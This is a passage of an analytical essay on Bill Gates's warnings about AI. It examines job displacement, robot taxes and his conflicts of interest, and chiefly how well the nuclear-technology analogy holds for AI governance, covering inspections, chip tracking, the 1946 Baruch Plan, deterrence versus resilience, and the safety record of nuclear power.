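His argument was mostly about work. People usually compare AI's effect on jobs to the move of American workers from farms to offices, which did not leave them permanently unemployed. Gates replied that this move took generations and that the new jobs used the human capacity to think. AI may replace that capacity, which would leave displaced workers with no obvious alternative work. This answers his own 2023 point that new technologies create jobs as well as destroy them. The argument is serious but unproven, because it depends on AI becoming good enough at nearly everything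 before people find new things to do for each other.

He still drew on precedent. The international body he wanted in August would borrow from nuclear weapons inspections, international aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer, though he said it would have to go beyond all three. The IAEA, his model in 2023, was now one of several. But he no longer inferred that people would cope with AI because they had coped before. He now used past successes to identify tools to try, and he openly doubted whether governments were capable of using them.

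CBS News' *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs* (2026) links to a video in which an MIT professor echoes the essay's warning that society is not prepared. The robot tax is more contentious, and economists had argued about it since Gates first proposed it. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, objected in 2017 that there was no good reason to single out robots when word processors and airport check-in machines also replace workers. He added that a tax on robots would make the country poorer and push production abroad, and that governments would do better to spread the gains through education and support for workers. Gates replied in 2026 that the tax system already favors robots over workers. An employer pays payroll taxes on a worker but can usually deduct the cost of a robot at once. That is a good argument for taxing the two equally, but it does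 not by itself justify a tax meant to slow automation.

Gates also has money at stake. He opens his August essay by saying that he made his fortune at Microsoft and is giving it away. Henshall noted in 2023 that Gates still owned part of Microsoft, one of the biggest investors in OpenAI, and Fortune reported that he had worked with OpenAI since 2016. These interests might help to explain his reassurance in 2023, but they don't fit well with his alarm in 2026, since a tax on AI tokens would cost Microsoft money. One of his December proposals, limits on removable safeguards, could help Microsoft. It would most restrict models that anyone can download and alter, which compete with the paid services that Microsoft and OpenAI sell. But Gates had a safety reason for that proposal, since in January he had named open-source tools as the likely route to a biological weapon.

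## How well does the comparison with nuclear technology hold?

At Stanford in 2019, Gates said that AI resembles nuclear technology in being both promising and dangerous, and that people had handled nuclear technology well so far. The resemblance is real, although the good and bad uses of nuclear technology are easier to separate than those of AI. The clean record since 1945 is weaker evidence of good handling than it sounds. In 2023 Gates added that a body like the IAEA might help to control AI. Inspections could work fairly well for the computer chips that train AI, but hardly at all for finished models.

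### One reaction, two uses

Reactors and bombs both run on fission. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and two or three neutrons that can split other nuclei. Reactor operators use materials that absorb neutrons to hold this chain reaction steady, so that each fission causes on average one more. In a bomb, each fission causes nearly two more, and the reaction multiplies through about 80 generations in roughly a millionth of a second.

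The fuel separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons designers want about 90%. Fuel at 5% cannot explode like a bomb, whatever its owner intends. Inspectors can measure the enrichment level, and the IAEA classes uranium at 20% or more as highly enriched.

Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are not fully separate. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to 5% for reactors can also enrich it to 90% for weapons, and reaching 5% takes more than half the work of reaching 90%. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a chemical plant can extract for weapons. India did this for its 1974 nuclear test, using a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. American planners in 1946 hoped to hand out "denatured" fuel that nobody could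 use in a bomb, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that this was technically impossible.

AI has no equivalent of an enrichment level. A model that can help a virologist design a vaccine can use much of the same biology to help someone else design a pathogen. Developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, or remove some dangerous material from its training data. Both methods are imprecise, and anyone with a copy of the model can often undo the refusals with a little more training. Regulators can measure how much computing power went into a model, but that is only a rough guide to its general ability, and they can't use it to tell what a user wants.

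*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, describes a proposal to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that a future treaty could distinguish between them. That might work for some military hardware, but it is hard to see how it would work for a general chatbot, because the same model has both the useful and the dangerous capabilities.

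Restricting AI would also be more expensive than restricting nuclear energy would have been in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nobody knew then what nuclear energy would be worth, and that only a few places used it. Businesses all over the world already depend on AI, so any limit on it would cause someone an immediate loss.

### What 74 years without nuclear war can show

"So far so good" was true when Gates said it. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, about 74 years earlier. That record is less reassuring the more likely it was to happen by luck.

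If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 74 years would be 0.99 to the 74th power, or about 48%. At a yearly risk of 2%, it would be about 22%, and at 4%, about 5%. So the record is good evidence against a yearly risk of 4% or more, but very weak evidence against a risk of 1%. Even a 1% yearly risk is high, because over another 74 years it would make a nuclear war slightly more likely than not.

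Historians can study near misses as well as the absence of nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped small charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer's later account, the captain thought war might have started and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, but others, including a senior officer named Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. The details are disputed, but if the account is even roughly right, the record of avoiding nuclear war depended that day on a few exhausted men.

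A defender of Gates's optimism could reply that governments learned from such events. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1963 to set up a direct communications link, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters between their navies. If these changes made war less likely, the risk today is lower than the average since 1945. That is plausible, though the learning was incomplete. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to recognize that the alarm was false.

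The same arithmetic gives almost no reassurance about AI. ChatGPT had been public for four years in November 2026. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 20% a year, there would have been a 41% chance of four years without one. The models also change every year, so a good record with weak systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. The argument about learning applies better to AI, provided that the early accidents are small enough for people to learn from them.

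### Governments and companies

Governments built nuclear technology, whereas companies are building AI. This difference had already come up at Stanford, and Zaidi and Dafoe list it first among the ways the nuclear comparison fails. They expect companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do.

The role of private companies in AI makes diplomacy harder, because companies do not sign treaties. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, argues that bodies like the United Nations are often ill-suited to direct participation by private firms, and often vehemently opposed to it. A government can keep an international promise about AI only if it can make its own companies comply.

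In 2026 the American government was mostly a customer of AI companies. In May, the military announced agreements with eight of them to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Newsday reported that the order created a voluntary process for companies to share advanced models with the government, and that Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

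Six companies then signed a White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord, which is voluntary, creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

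That may be slightly too harsh, since the companies agreed to external as well as internal audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) also says the White House was considering making the accord binding. Until it does, no official can use the accord to enter a data centre or stop a release.

Private ownership does not rule out strict control. Companies own most American nuclear power stations, but they need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build or run one, and they must show that the design is safe. Hatz found that researchers who study this kind of domestic regulation are fairly optimistic about adapting it to AI. One idea they borrow is "affirmative safety", under which a developer must demonstrate that certain risks stay below a set threshold. In December 2026, American AI companies needed no such licence. On this point, the civilian nuclear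 industry is a better model for AI than the bomb programme.

### Counting uranium and counting chips

Countries declare to the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium they hold and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, check what has come in and gone out, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They aim to detect quickly if a country diverts a "significant quantity", roughly the amount it would need for one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

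The method works because the material is scarce, hard to make and easy to trace. To produce it, a country needs either an enrichment plant or both a reactor and a chemical plant. Inspectors can also wipe a surface with a cloth and use the tiny particles it picks up to learn what went on in a building. Even so, Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they were mostly checking the sites Iraq had declared. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look beyond declared sites, but only in countries that agreed to them.

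A finished AI model is a file containing its weights, the numerical settings that training produced. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. Stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves the inventory a kilogram short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. In a 2015 open letter quoted in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), AI researchers made a similar point about autonomous weapons, writing that unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons would need "no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials".

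The best reply is that inspectors could count the hardware instead. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that governments should track these chips much as they track enriched uranium, and notes that satellites can see large data centres. Baker's 2023 study of arms control, which Hatz reviews, concludes that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than the nuclear checks that have succeeded, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in time.

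Counting chips should work for large training projects, at least for a while. It works less well once a model is trained, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Hatz also notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no nuclear parallel. The threshold number of chips would also fall over time, since better methods keep reducing how many are needed to reach a given level of AI, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is now.

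The comparison also has a political weakness, because an AI agency would have to start with the countries that the IAEA inspects least. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers are largely exempt, and they include the United States and China, the two leaders in AI.

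### The failure of 1946

Governments once considered an agency much stronger than the IAEA. In March 1946, American consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself, because they thought inspections alone would not be enough. The authority's plants would be spread among many countries so that no country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

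Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, made the plan tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto, and an early survey of Soviet uranium. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the UN commission on 14 June (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, starting with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction within three months of existing ones, which only the United States had.

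The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the commission voted in December, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The IAEA was founded in 1957. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes it as much weaker than the authority the planners had wanted.

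Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin considered vital to his country's survival. Whichever side acted first would also have had to give something up before it knew whether the other would follow. Many American officials saw little need to compromise because they expected to keep their monopoly for years.

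An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same problems. Counting chips might reveal less than a survey of uranium mines did in 1946, but inspectors would soon want to know what the chips were doing, which could involve military work or a company's most valuable secrets. Hatz cites research suggesting that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into a single case, and different leaders might have done better.

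### Deterrence or resilience

Researchers disagree about how far to follow the nuclear example. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for AI arms control. Hatz is more careful, and argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, for instance by showing which policies not to copy. (She reviewed only works that set out to draw nuclear lessons, so a favourable verdict was likely.)

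Hendrycks and colleagues borrow most from nuclear deterrence, under which neither Cold War superpower could attack the other without expecting devastating retaliation. They propose an AI version called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a country that tries to build superintelligence first can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres.

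The strongest argument for deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) is that it requires no trust. The paper says that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If that is right, the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anybody signs a treaty, and the sensible response is to make deterrence stable.

Deterrence is harder to keep stable with AI than with nuclear weapons. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from having more, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. Nuclear deterrence also threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas AI deterrence requires a country to strike first, based on uncertain evidence about what is happening inside a rival's computers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues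 that sabotage would slow AI down but not stop it permanently, and that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a separate species. They apply this view to the control of AI in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly and was enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months.

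They draw their best argument from this. If restrictions delay AI's spread by only a few months, governments should focus on preparing for what comes next. If governments want a longer delay, they will have to license models, restrict downloadable ones, and keep tightening the rules as the technology improves. Even then, one cheaper training method could make the restrictions ineffective. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society harder to hurt, for example by fixing software in hospitals and power grids or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

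Resilience works better against cyberattacks than against pandemics, because engineers can often patch software in days, while vaccines take months to develop and distribute. Screening DNA orders is also a search for a bottleneck, but in the laboratory rather than the computer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has done little of this work so far. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, so the two camps are closer on immediate policy than you would expect from their comparisons.

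Deterrence between superpowers offers little help against Gates's main fear in 2026, a small group with a biological weapon, because terrorists have no large data centre to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead try to keep chips and dangerous models out of terrorists' hands. That could delay an attack, but models are easy to copy, so it is a poor substitute for defences in the physical world.

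### The lesson from nuclear energy

Nuclear power, the hopeful half of Gates's comparison, supports a different warning, that fear can hold back a useful technology. The Oxford-based research site Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The figure is 2.8 for gas and 24.6 for coal, mostly because of air pollution. Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll vary widely, but even a tenfold increase in the nuclear figure would leave it far below coal's.

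Germany sped up the closure of its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last three in 2023. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, largely because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. An AI policy that delayed a good medical tool could do similar harm, and few people would notice, because it is hard to identify the people the tool would have helped.

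The lesson has limits. Fear is only one reason countries have built so few reactors, and high construction costs are another. Strict regulation helped produce the good safety record, so it is a weak argument for regulating AI lightly. The worst reactor accident was also much smaller than the worst disaster Gates now fears from AI.

Gates has a financial interest in this part of the comparison. He founded TerraPower in 2008, and *Bill Gates on the future of nuclear energy, AI* (Kim, 2023) reported that the company planned to open a plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 2030. The reactor is cooled with liquid sodium instead of water, which reduces the risk from high pressure. Gates said, "We've solved all the areas where there have been safety challenges," which is a strong claim about an unbuilt plant. But he also praised the American nuclear regulator as the best in the world and welcomed its long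 review of the design.

TerraPower had expected to buy the plant's fuel from Russia, and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 delayed the project. The fuel also raises the problem of dual use again. It is uranium enriched to just under 20%, well above the level used in ordinary power stations and just below the IAEA's threshold for highly enriched uranium. In 2024 a group of scientists argued in the journal *Science* that a country could make a bomb from such fuel without enriching it further.
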